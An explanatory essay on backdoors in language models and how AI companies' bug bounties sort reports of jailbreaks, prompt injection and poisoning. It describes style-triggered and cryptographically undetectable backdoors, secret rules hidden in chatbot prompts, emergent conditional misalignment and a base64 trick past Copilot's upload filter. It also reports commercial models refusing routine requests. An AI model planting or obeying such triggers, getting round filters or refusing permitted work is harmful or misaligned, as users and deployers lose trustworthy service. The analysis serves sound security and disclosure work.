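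*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses writing styles as triggers, including legal language and imitations of the Bible. A secret prompt triggered by biblical style succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4. In the paper's scenario, a company adopts a model whose supplier has concealed the prompt in its configuration. The attacker emails the company in the chosen style, and the company's assistant adds the attacker's link to its summary or reply. The prompt is hidden from the company operating the assistant as well as from its users, so the company is a victim too.

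### Whether the model, the product or the builder is at fault

A model that applies the secret rule is following its builder's instructions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger models' higher success rates to their better instruction-following, which customers normally want. The builder is also a legitimate source of instructions, unlike a stranger who plants text in an email. Training models to ignore conditional rules in system prompts would break many honest chatbots, such as one that gives the returns address whenever a customer mentions a faulty item.

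The researchers tried adding a line before each text that told the model to ignore the special instruction. It helped in most cases, but GPT-3.5's obedience to a word rule fell only from 99.8 to 98.5 per cent. This defence also requires the user to suspect that something is wrong.

A model, or the company that hosts it, may struggle to distinguish a rule that cheats users from an honest one. Zhang and colleagues planted a secret rule in 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and asked models to look for it. Checking the prompts sentence by sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found every planted rule but also flagged 5.8 and 7.7 per cent of honest prompts respectively. Across about three million custom chatbots, an error rate of 5.8 per cent would mean 174,000 false alarms. Honest prompts also contain many conditions, and whether a condition is dishonest depends on what the builder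 has promised users.

The fault therefore lies mainly with the builder, who wrote the rule and concealed it. From the users' point of view, the product is defective because it doesn't do what its description says. The underlying model may need no repair. The host should withdraw the chatbot and close the builder's account, and it bears some blame if it approved the prompt carelessly. In the scenario with biblical emails, by the same reasoning, the supplier of the configured model is to blame, since the company that deployed it could not have read the prompt.

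### Four senses of "hidden"

"Hidden behaviour" can mean behaviour that is undocumented, unknown to users, unknown to the developer, or impossible to find by inspecting the system. These conditions often occur separately.

The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that let law enforcement agencies decrypt messages. AT&T built it into a secure telephone, the TSD-3600, and did not mention this ability in the manual, although news coverage had made it widely known. Zdziarski treats the mechanism in the telephone as a backdoor, since press coverage is not disclosure by the manufacturer. Conversely, a behaviour can be documented but unknown to users who never read the manual. It is fair to require a supplier to tell its customers about a behaviour, but unfair to require it to make sure that they read the documentation.

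The rigged chatbot's builder knows about the rule in its prompt, but its users don't, and the company that trained the model probably doesn't either. The rule is hidden only by restricted access, since anyone allowed to read the prompt could find it in a minute. Even the developer doesn't know the secret word, and can read all the weights without recognising what they contain.

Who needs a warning depends on who is unaware of the behaviour. If only the users are unaware, the supplier is the suspect. If the developer is unaware too, the developer is a victim and is probably best placed to investigate.

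### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some backdoors are hidden in a much stronger sense. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

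Write h for an honestly trained model and h̃ for the tampered one, with outputs of 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The attack consists of two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains the model and also produces a secret key, bk:

(h̃, bk) ← Backdoor

The second, Activate, takes an application x and the key, and returns a slightly different application x′ that gets the opposite decision:

x′ ← Activate(x; bk), where h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

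The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish h̃ from h. In the "black-box" version, the inspector can only submit applications and see the decisions. In the stronger "white-box" version, the inspector can also read every weight.

For the black-box version, the researchers use digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model that treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of certain numbers, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker reverses the decision. Ordinary tests will practically never contain a valid signature. An inspector who reads the model may notice the checker, which the researchers do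 not disguise, but cannot produce an application that activates it.

Their white-box constructions apply to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker uses honest data and an honest training procedure but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can tell them from genuine ones. The weakness is that Activate merely adds the key to the application:

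x′ = x + bk

Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key.

The key is meant to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that happen to fool a model, and anyone might discover one. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Such a mechanism is perfectly hidden, but it is not a backdoor by our working definition because it gives its owner no special power.

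Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the idea to networks that a company has scrambled to protect its trade secrets. Their backdoors resist inspection of the weights, and seeing some activated inputs does not help anyone create more. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a demanding cryptographic technique. Text has no final digits to adjust, as numerical inputs do, so for language models the researchers use steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. They assume that a suitable steganographic function exists, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

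The result of Bogdanov and colleagues, from July 2026, is stronger in one respect. It concerns pairs of very different inputs that a model treats as almost the same, so an attacker might make one image pass for another. The key is a list of numbers z, and adding it to any input x gives a partner with nearly the same output. The researchers measure the power this confers by dividing the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets:

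strength = (outsider's best result) / (key holder's worst result)

A value above 1 means the key holder always does better than any outsider. In this construction, the first layer compresses n numbers into m, and the strength grows exponentially with n/m.

The earlier constructions relied on limits to the inspector's computing power. Here the tampered and honest models are statistically close, with a distance ε that is roughly proportional to √(m/n) if one ignores logarithmic terms. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose an honest or a tampered model and gives it to an inspector. However powerful the inspector's computer, the probability of a correct guess is at most

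½ + ε/2

If ε is 0.02, that is 51 per cent. The honest models also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody can find them in a practical amount of time. A model is therefore backdoored because its trainer knows the key, a fact that even a complete description of the model would leave out.

The theorem applies to networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so it does not cover today's chatbots. A secret word planted by poisoning the training data may be easier to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such tampering usually leaves traces. Their results still show that passing an inspection does not guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. A customer could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier used them.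 Adding noise to each input can also disable an undetected backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input will be.

### Secrets that are not backdoors

Most confidential system prompts are benign. For example, a maths tutor may have an instruction, hidden from its students, to give hints instead of full answers. Somebody wrote the instruction deliberately, the documentation may omit it, and it may apply only when a student demands the full answer. But it still supports the disclosed purpose of teaching mathematics and gives nobody power over the system.

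A shop assistant secretly instructed to recommend the shop's own brands is less innocent. Customers who expected impartial advice have reason to complain, and a regulator might agree. But no one can use the instruction to gain access to anything the system protects, so it is a deceptive feature, and calling it a backdoor would obscure the deception.

Undocumented features may also be jokes. Suppose a programmer trains a chatbot to answer in verse whenever a user types the programmer's date of birth. The behaviour is deliberate, has a trigger, and is unknown to both the users and the programmer's employer. The employer may object, but anyone who learns the date can use it only to get answers in verse.

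However, an undocumented feature can be harmful even if its purpose is innocent. Apple's file relay service ran on millions of iPhones and other devices without their users' knowledge. In iOS 7 and earlier, it let a computer paired with the device copy data without the encryption that a backup password was supposed to provide. Apple said the service collected diagnostic information, but makers of forensic software used it in products for the police.

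Zdziarski says that file relay lacked users' consent and, in his opinion, was open to undisclosed actors. He leaves open whether Apple's engineers meant to bypass the encryption. If they did, even just for their own use, the service was a backdoor. If they overlooked the effect, it was a badly designed diagnostic tool, though it gave outsiders the same access in both cases.

### A backdoor that everybody knows about

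Research made file relay public in 2014, but users had no way to disable it before Apple did so in later updates. Although it was no longer hidden during that time, users were hardly better off. They still had not consented to it, because learning about something people cannot refuse does not amount to consent.

The same could happen to the secret word. Suppose a newspaper prints it and the developer leaves the poisoned model in service. Every reader can now get past the refusals, so the model is more dangerous. Our working definition requires an undisclosed behaviour, and "undisclosed" should refer to what the supplier told people before they accepted the system. An exposed backdoor then remains a backdoor, and it is also a publicly known vulnerability. If we took the definition literally, the backdoor would cease to exist on the day the newspaper printed the word.

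This amendment makes the label depend on the person. Somebody who downloads the model after reading the newspaper, perhaps to study it, has knowingly accepted the behaviour. Zdziarski similarly suggests that a government employee who knew all about the Clipper chip might regard the telephone as an internal surveillance device. Researchers often use the word "backdoor" without implying that anybody is deceived. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, openly analyse triggers that make the Gaperon language models switch languages, and call them backdoors. They found that the triggers mostly work through parts of the model that already handle language choice. Used this way, "backdoor" means a kind of mechanism, a definition that is useful for studying models but less useful for deciding whether anyone has done wrong.

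Disclosure does not make a mechanism acceptable either. If a manufacturer openly told customers that government agencies could install spyware through its updates, Zdziarski would call the update service a surveillance tool rather than a backdoor, and consider it much worse. Likewise, if a vendor disclosed a switch that let it read all its customers' conversations, the switch would not meet the test for a backdoor, but customers would still have good reason to avoid the product.

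### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

A model can also acquire a hidden reaction by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of preventing this and found that the misbehaviour sometimes survived under particular conditions.

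In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The researchers asked the model general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a maritime theme. None of the answers to a user bored on a road trip were harmful or otherwise misaligned, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time if the question mentioned the maritime industry and never if it did not.

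The researchers put the poison in the recipes on purpose, so this behaviour was not wholly accidental. But none of the recipes showed the model how to respond to a bored fisherman. During training, the model generalised what it learned from fish dishes to other conversations about the sea.

Another experiment is closer to an innocent accident. The training data contained insecure code that users had explicitly requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a class on security. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 behaved well on standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers added a similar remark about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

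Additional training on good behaviour may hide a problem instead of removing it. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4 per cent of the time. With only 20 per cent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have approved both models.

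Commercial models have milder quirks of this kind. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched models from late 2025 for ordinary behaviours that appear in the wrong context. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. The researchers attribute such errors to accidental patterns in the separate datasets that developers combine in post-training. They traced several failures to specific patterns in the data of Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published all of its data.

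Their program adjusts its requests to find as many failures as it can, so its results don't measure failure rates in normal use. All 75 final outputs from each of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were unjustified refusals, compared with 1 per cent of the 75 from Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers reworded the requests and repeated them, the models still typically failed tens of per cent of the time.

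These reactions are undocumented and unknown to users, and the developer does not know about them either until somebody finds them. Some researchers call similar weaknesses "natural backdoors". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses the term for trigger-like vulnerabilities that arise from harmless training data in models that process code. The tennis ball that misleads image classifiers would be another example.

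"Backdoor" is best reserved for behaviour that somebody planted deliberately. Whoever planted a trigger may already be using it, may have sold it and may have planted others, so the developer has to look for that person as well as repair the model. If a trigger arose by accident, the developer can retrain the model and improve the tests without suspecting the staff. "Vulnerability" already covers an accidental trigger that people can exploit to violate a security policy, whereas a model that disputes correct arithmetic has a fault.

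One case falls awkwardly between the two. Suppose an employee who is responsible for reporting security problems discovers that an unusual phrase happens to remove a model's refusals, but keeps quiet and sells the phrase. Nobody introduced the behaviour on purpose, but someone with a duty to remove it is now deliberately preserving it for secret use. It seems fair to call this a backdoor, and "planted" in our working definition should include it. An outsider who finds the phrase and keeps it secret is exploiting a vulnerability, because they had no part in leaving it there.

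### Deniability and proof of intent

If a backdoor must be placed deliberately, a person accused of planting one can always claim that it was an accident. Zdziarski allows that a manufacturer might leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but says this is hard to demonstrate. Thomas and Francillon's deniable backdoor presents the same difficulty because it looks like a programming error.

The builder of the rigged chatbot has the least room for denial, because the prompt states the rule in plain words. Even then, the purpose of the rule may be disputable. A builder who labels every review containing "refund" as negative might have wanted a crude shortcut, since people who mention refunds are often unhappy. The same explanation would be absurd for "cf" and unconvincing for the name of the builder's main competitor.

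A poisoned model contains no such sentence, so an investigator has to argue from its behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that a planted trigger can work imprecisely, as one might expect only of an accidental one. Its experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger such as a code string or a future date. The resulting misbehaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger and also appeared without it. Adding a constraint during training confined it to the trigger. A vague trigger therefore does not rule out a deliberate attack. A harmful reaction that occurs only with one arbitrary string is more suspicious, since somebody probably had to work to make it so narrow.

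Even that would not prove bad intent, because an ownership watermark also relies on a precise trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the same key, a list of numbers, can let a malicious trainer fool a model or an honest trainer prove who made it. As with the two models that reacted to "marmalade", the difference is what the trainer told customers and did with the key.

The key to an undetectable backdoor is very strong evidence against a trainer who denies planting it, although the model itself offers almost none. For the models in the 2026 theorem, an investigator who finds a suspected key on the trainer's computer can check it by running the model on just two inputs. Under the cryptographic assumptions, nobody could have worked out a valid key from the finished model in a practical amount of time, so whoever has the key must have planted the backdoor or got the key from someone who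 did. A trainer who has destroyed every copy of the key can't be exposed this way, but can no longer use the backdoor.

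## How AI companies sort the reports they receive

Someone who discovers that an odd word removes a chatbot's refusals usually has only a prompt and an output, without training records or a secret key. If they report it to the company that runs the chatbot, an employee has to decide which team should look at it, whether to pay for it and whether it deserves a public registry number, often before anybody knows the cause. Many AI companies have written rules for these decisions. Most of the rules belong to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and they show what each company counts as a "vulnerability" in practice.

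### OpenAI's two bounties and its CVE policy

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. OpenAI (2025) considers only technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Like NVIDIA's paraphrase of the CVE definition, OpenAI's version has no clause about violating a security policy.

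OpenAI also generally gives no CVE number to a flaw on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. It reserves numbers mainly for software that people have installed and may need to update. A planted instruction that made ChatGPT send a user's files to a stranger could therefore be a security flaw by OpenAI's own standard and still never appear on the CVE list. Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw does have a number, even though customers had nothing to update. A missing entry is thus weak evidence about what a company regards as a vulnerability.

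In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its Security Bug Bounty. The new program accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The first risk it lists is an attacker's text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Reports of planted instructions therefore go first to the safety bounty, even though this case fits the CVE definition better than any of the others. Staff from both programs sort the reports and may move them from one to the other "depending on scope and ownership". If a user can reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI asks for the report to go to the security bounty.

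A hijacking attack has to work at least 50 per cent of the time to qualify. This saves OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can send more than one email. If each email succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An injection that works one time in five is too unreliable to qualify for the bounty, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

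OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company sometimes invites researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent. It won't pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix in definite steps. A phishing email might not count as user harm, because the victim may not use ChatGPT.

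### Two buyers of jailbreaks

Anthropic pays for some of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's public bounty leaves out. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a new universal jailbreak can earn up to $35,000. It has to defeat the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen Claude's inputs and outputs, and extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions shown only to accepted participants. The payment rises with the detail and accuracy of the answers. A jailbreak that only produced a phishing email would earn nothing. Reports of ordinary technical flaws, such as SQL injection in the company's own systems, go to a separate channel.

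Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's programme therefore pays like a security bounty but has stricter rules on publication.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that buys flaws in other companies' models. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered these rewards:

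| Flaw | Reward |
|---|---|
| Extracting a model's weights or details of its architecture | $15,000 |
| Injecting harmful or misleading material into the data a model reads or produces | $5,000 |
| Using a model's ability to run code to escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs | $2,500 |
| Getting past a safety guardrail to obtain restricted content | $500–$1,000 |
| Extracting a system prompt | $100 |

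All five appear under the heading of vulnerabilities. 0DIN's list of models includes 12 from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic. Among other exceptions, 0DIN doesn't accept ways to get Claude to discuss illicit substances, and it won't pay for the system prompts of nearly all the models. It has no such exception for phishing, so someone who got past Claude's refusal to write a phishing email could probably sell the method to 0DIN for several hundred dollars, although Anthropic's own bounty would pay nothing for it.

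The low price suggests that such methods are plentiful or that Mozilla thinks each one does little harm. Security bounties also pay little for minor bugs, so the price does not show whether these methods are vulnerabilities.

### Harm to another user

Google introduced a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports a top base reward of $20,000, which bonuses can raise to $30,000. A flaw qualifies only if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a qualifying example very close to the planted instruction, an injected prompt that makes the model summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

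SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* seems to conflict with this, since it lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as exclusions. The summary in Briefly's article of the same title limits the exclusion to "content-related" injections. An injection that only changes what a model writes would then earn no reward, whereas one that takes a victim's data could qualify. Google still wants reports of content problems but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle them.

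Google's list also includes "phishing enablement". According to Briefly, the attacker has to place lasting code on a Google-branded page that other users will see, with no warning that the material came from a user. Victims then trust the page because Google appears to have written it. Asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a phishing email doesn't fit this category because it doesn't exploit such a page.

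In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* gave a reason for handling abuse differently from security vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities require a fix, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google usually keeps the feature and adds protection against large-scale exploitation. The distinction is sensible for choosing a remedy, but a feature can also be a vulnerability, as Tymshare's compiler showed.

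Microsoft's November 2024 severity classification for AI systems depends most explicitly on who is harmed. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating falls to important. If the attacker only influences the output, Microsoft treats the case as a "content-related issue" and judges it separately under its responsible AI principles. Microsoft (2025) similarly observes that only some of the ways an injection can manipulate a model's output lead to specific security impacts.

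The bounty follows the same principle. In December 2025, Microsoft said that reports of injections that affect only the attacker typically earn no reward. By May 2026, it was also telling researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, even though some of its own products run on them. This instruction is based on who can repair the flaw, not on how harmful it is.

GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, applies a narrower version of the test to its coding agent. GitHub already knows that people can use text in a project's files or comments to try to influence the agent, and it lists such injections as ineligible. A report should instead show that the agent reached something outside the repository it was working on, or that its changes were merged without the required review.

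### Four reports under five sets of rules

The table shows where the five organisations would most likely direct a report of each of four cases. In the secret-word case, the reporter has found the word but has no evidence of poisoning.

| | Plain request | Evaded refusal | Planted instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content report, no reward | No reward outside private campaigns | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Treated as a jailbreak |
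| Anthropic | Outside the jailbreak bounty | Outside it, unless universal and effective on the biological questions | Probably the channel for technical flaws | Up to $35,000 if it also defeats the classifiers |
| Google | Content report, no reward | Content report, no reward | AI reward programme | Treated as a jailbreak |
| Microsoft | Content-related issue | Content-related issue | Critical or important | Content-related issue |
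| 0DIN | Nothing, as no guardrail was bypassed | $500–$1,000 | Probably $5,000 | $500–$1,000 |

The planted instruction is the only case in which all five organisations probably have a better place to send the report than a content team. They also largely agree on the plain request, but they differ on the evaded refusal, mainly over whether to pay for the report.

The last column shows a practical weakness in these rules. A reporter who finds the secret word sees only a universal jailbreak, and some companies reject jailbreak reports before anyone investigates the cause, so the developer may miss a poisoned dataset. At Anthropic, the word might fail because the classifiers are separate from the model and could block a harmful answer even if the poisoned model produced one.

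Evidence of poisoning would change the result at Microsoft, which rates poisoning as critical if the model makes decisions about other users or writes content for them, and as low if only the attacker sees the content. A public chatbot with a secret word fits both descriptions, because many people use the model but only the poisoner sees the harmful answers. Microsoft bases severity on how the affected model is used, which favours "critical". An assessor who considered only the poisoned answers could choose "low", since the person who later receives the phishing email is not a user of the chatbot.

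### What most vendors' policies cover

The five organisations above have unusually detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, sampled 264 companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. Ninety-six companies, or 36 per cent, had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI problems in their policies.

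The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 short units and labelled each by topic. As a check, two of them labelled 100 units independently and reached a kappa score of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. They then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of problem. The table below includes the kinds closest to the example cases.

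| Kind of problem | Accepted | Excluded | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | The result of the planted instruction |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | The planted instruction |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | The secret word |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | The plain request |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | The evaded refusal |

Piao and colleagues report that 71 per cent of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, and 27 per cent of the 11 that mention jailbreaking accept reports of that. Of all 264 companies, only about 4 per cent explicitly accept reports of prompt injection and about 1 per cent accept reports of jailbreaks. Most of the others say nothing about AI, so a reporter has to guess whether they accept such reports. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty and Google's AI programme began.

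The counts nevertheless fit the pattern in the larger companies' rules. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Policies accepted harmful output more often than jailbreaking, which is surprising if bypassing a safeguard makes a report more like a security matter. One possible reason is that the category "harmful or insecure output" is mixed and may include output that another program executes.

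Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved content safety, whereas vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws. The database can't show which kind of harm is more common, because it depends on reports from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a data leak that a company has quietly repaired. But the comparison suggests that bounty programs often exclude the problems that members of the public notice.

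The public registry contains few AI entries of any sort. Maugeri used a group of cooperating language models to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025, with some models proposing a category and others criticising the choice. The percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Category | Share of entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain, mostly conventional flaws in AI software | 1.05% | 1,340 |
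| Adversarial AI, such as attacks on a model's behaviour | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The adversarial category is so small relative to the collection that a low error rate could account for nearly all of it. If the models had wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the unrelated entries as adversarial, that would have produced about 630 entries. The larger share for the supply chain is easier to believe, because it agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that many AI entries concern the software around a model. Neither share measures how often attacks on models occur, because assigners with rules like OpenAI's leave out jailbreaks and most flaws in hosted services, however common they are.

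### The dispute over John Russell's reports

The cybersecurity engineer John Russell reported four problems in the Copilot assistant to Microsoft, which declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. According to the security company TecnetOne, the problems included direct and indirect prompt injection that revealed the system prompt, a way around the restrictions on file uploads, and the ability to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. The technology press reported the disagreement in January 2026.

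The upload problem received the most attention. Copilot refuses certain types of file, but Russell converted a forbidden file into base64, a standard way to write any file as plain text, and uploaded the text. He could then reconstruct the file within the session. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), citing the original BleepingComputer article, reports that another researcher agreed this was a vulnerability. Some critics thought Russell had merely found that Copilot checked input insufficiently.

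Russell also said that Claude refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted. He concluded that the problem must lie in Microsoft's checks and not, as others had argued, in the limits of language models in general. Microsoft replied that the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. Its statement, quoted by Mynavi News, said that a report could be out of scope if the finder had crossed no security boundary, if the effect was confined to the finder's own environment, or if the information revealed was of low privilege and did not count as a vulnerability.

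The comparison with Claude is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked the inputs, but it doesn't show that Microsoft needed to. To establish a security failure, Russell would have had to show what the restrictions protected.

Microsoft has the better argument about the system prompt. It had long listed prompt extraction as out of scope in its published classification, and 0DIN won't pay for Copilot's system prompt either. TecnetOne cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, that exposing a system prompt matters if the prompt contains secrets or enforces a security rule. The commands are a similar case, because running commands inside an isolated environment is different from escaping it, and 0DIN pays only for an escape.

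The file upload is harder to dismiss. The classification of Russell's report depends on why Microsoft blocks certain files, which the public arguments do not establish. If the block is meant to protect Microsoft's servers from malicious programs, he bypassed a security control, even though he harmed nobody. He did not if the block exists only because Copilot can't display those files properly.

Requiring a demonstrated effect on another user also has a drawback, because a company may dismiss a weakness that forms part of a serious attack. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three weaknesses in Copilot that were not especially worrying separately but together allowed an attacker to steal data. Microsoft gave the combination a CVE number, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. Someone who had found only one of them might well have received the same reply as Russell.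 A company can reasonably refuse to pay for every harmless-looking weakness, but it should record those it declines in case another researcher later finds the rest of the chain.

A company may also decline a report because it considers another protection sufficient. When the security firm Tenable reported a prompt injection in GitHub Copilot Chat that worked through a filename, the vendor replied that its Workspace Trust feature should prevent the attack. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that the firm first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub directed the firm to a bounty platform it could not use, and it submitted the report through Microsoft four weeks later, on 6 August.

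### FLARE-AI and the case for one form

Delays like Tenable's are one reason for a shared reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that researchers often did not know where to send a report, and that when a flaw affected several companies' models, the reporter had to fill in a different form for each company. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, for example, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

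FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, which its designers define as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on "safety, security, or other undesirable effects". The definition is close to the CVE Program's but covers more than security policies. A person who sees a chatbot write a phishing email can therefore report it without arguing that the chatbot has a vulnerability. Reporters first answer questions that classify the problem, and their answers determine which other fields they see. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and handle it themselves.

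Early classification also matters for reports about sexual images of children, because possessing such images can be a crime whatever the person's intentions. A reporter who attached one as evidence could break the law. FLARE-AI includes guidance on this, but only one of the 12 existing systems did.

Asking people to label their reports can help specialists find security bugs among a much larger number of complaints about content. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 20 concern security, and its specialists have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they will read about two of the security reports. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the people reporting security bugs label them correctly and 5 per cent of the others choose the security label by mistake. The security queue will contain 18 real bugs and 49 other reports, and the specialists can read all 67.

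A single form can therefore work if most reporters classify their findings honestly, but rewards can discourage honesty. If only security reports earned money and half of the other 980 reporters chose the security label hoping to be paid, the queue would grow to 508 reports. The specialists would then read only three or four of the 18 bug reports. Separate bounties have the same problem, since people can also submit content complaints to a security bounty.

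The better defence is for the company to check the labels at the start and move reports between teams, as OpenAI does. FLARE-AI makes that easier by giving recipients the same information in a standard format. But it does not settle the dispute between Russell and Microsoft, because Microsoft would still apply its own criteria to the reports and the reporter would still want to be paid.

### A concept of vulnerability or a division of work

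Much in these rules appears to be administrative. OpenAI moves reports according to which team is responsible for the problem, and its policy denying CVE numbers to jailbreaks still uses the word "vulnerabilities" for them. Anthropic pays more for one kind of jailbreak than Google's maximum for any AI flaw, but bars the finder from publishing it. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard and a vulnerability identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and say that safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second.

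Of the 26 reasons for vendors' exclusions that Piao and colleagues counted, 15 concern whether something is a vulnerability. Seven of these were that the behaviour was expected of a model, and eight were that the reporter had shown too little impact. The other 11 were that the vendor couldn't reproduce the problem, couldn't patch it or accepted the low risk. Those are reasons for not spending time or money on a flaw, and they would apply equally well to a genuine vulnerability.

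The rules still have a concept behind them. Companies with very different budgets and products agree that a report belongs with security, or at least with a team that pays for serious flaws, when an attacker uses a model to take another user's data or act with that user's permissions. The CVE definition covers roughly the same cases even without its clause on implicit policies. Companies disagree when nobody but the person typing has used the system, and in those cases they have the most freedom to decide what they will pay for.

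The concept also leaves out some harms. A test based on harm to "another user" protects customers, who can complain or switch to a competitor, but not people who receive a phishing email. Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks and OpenAI's private campaigns take more account of people who don't use the product, since most victims of a biological attack would never have used the chatbot.
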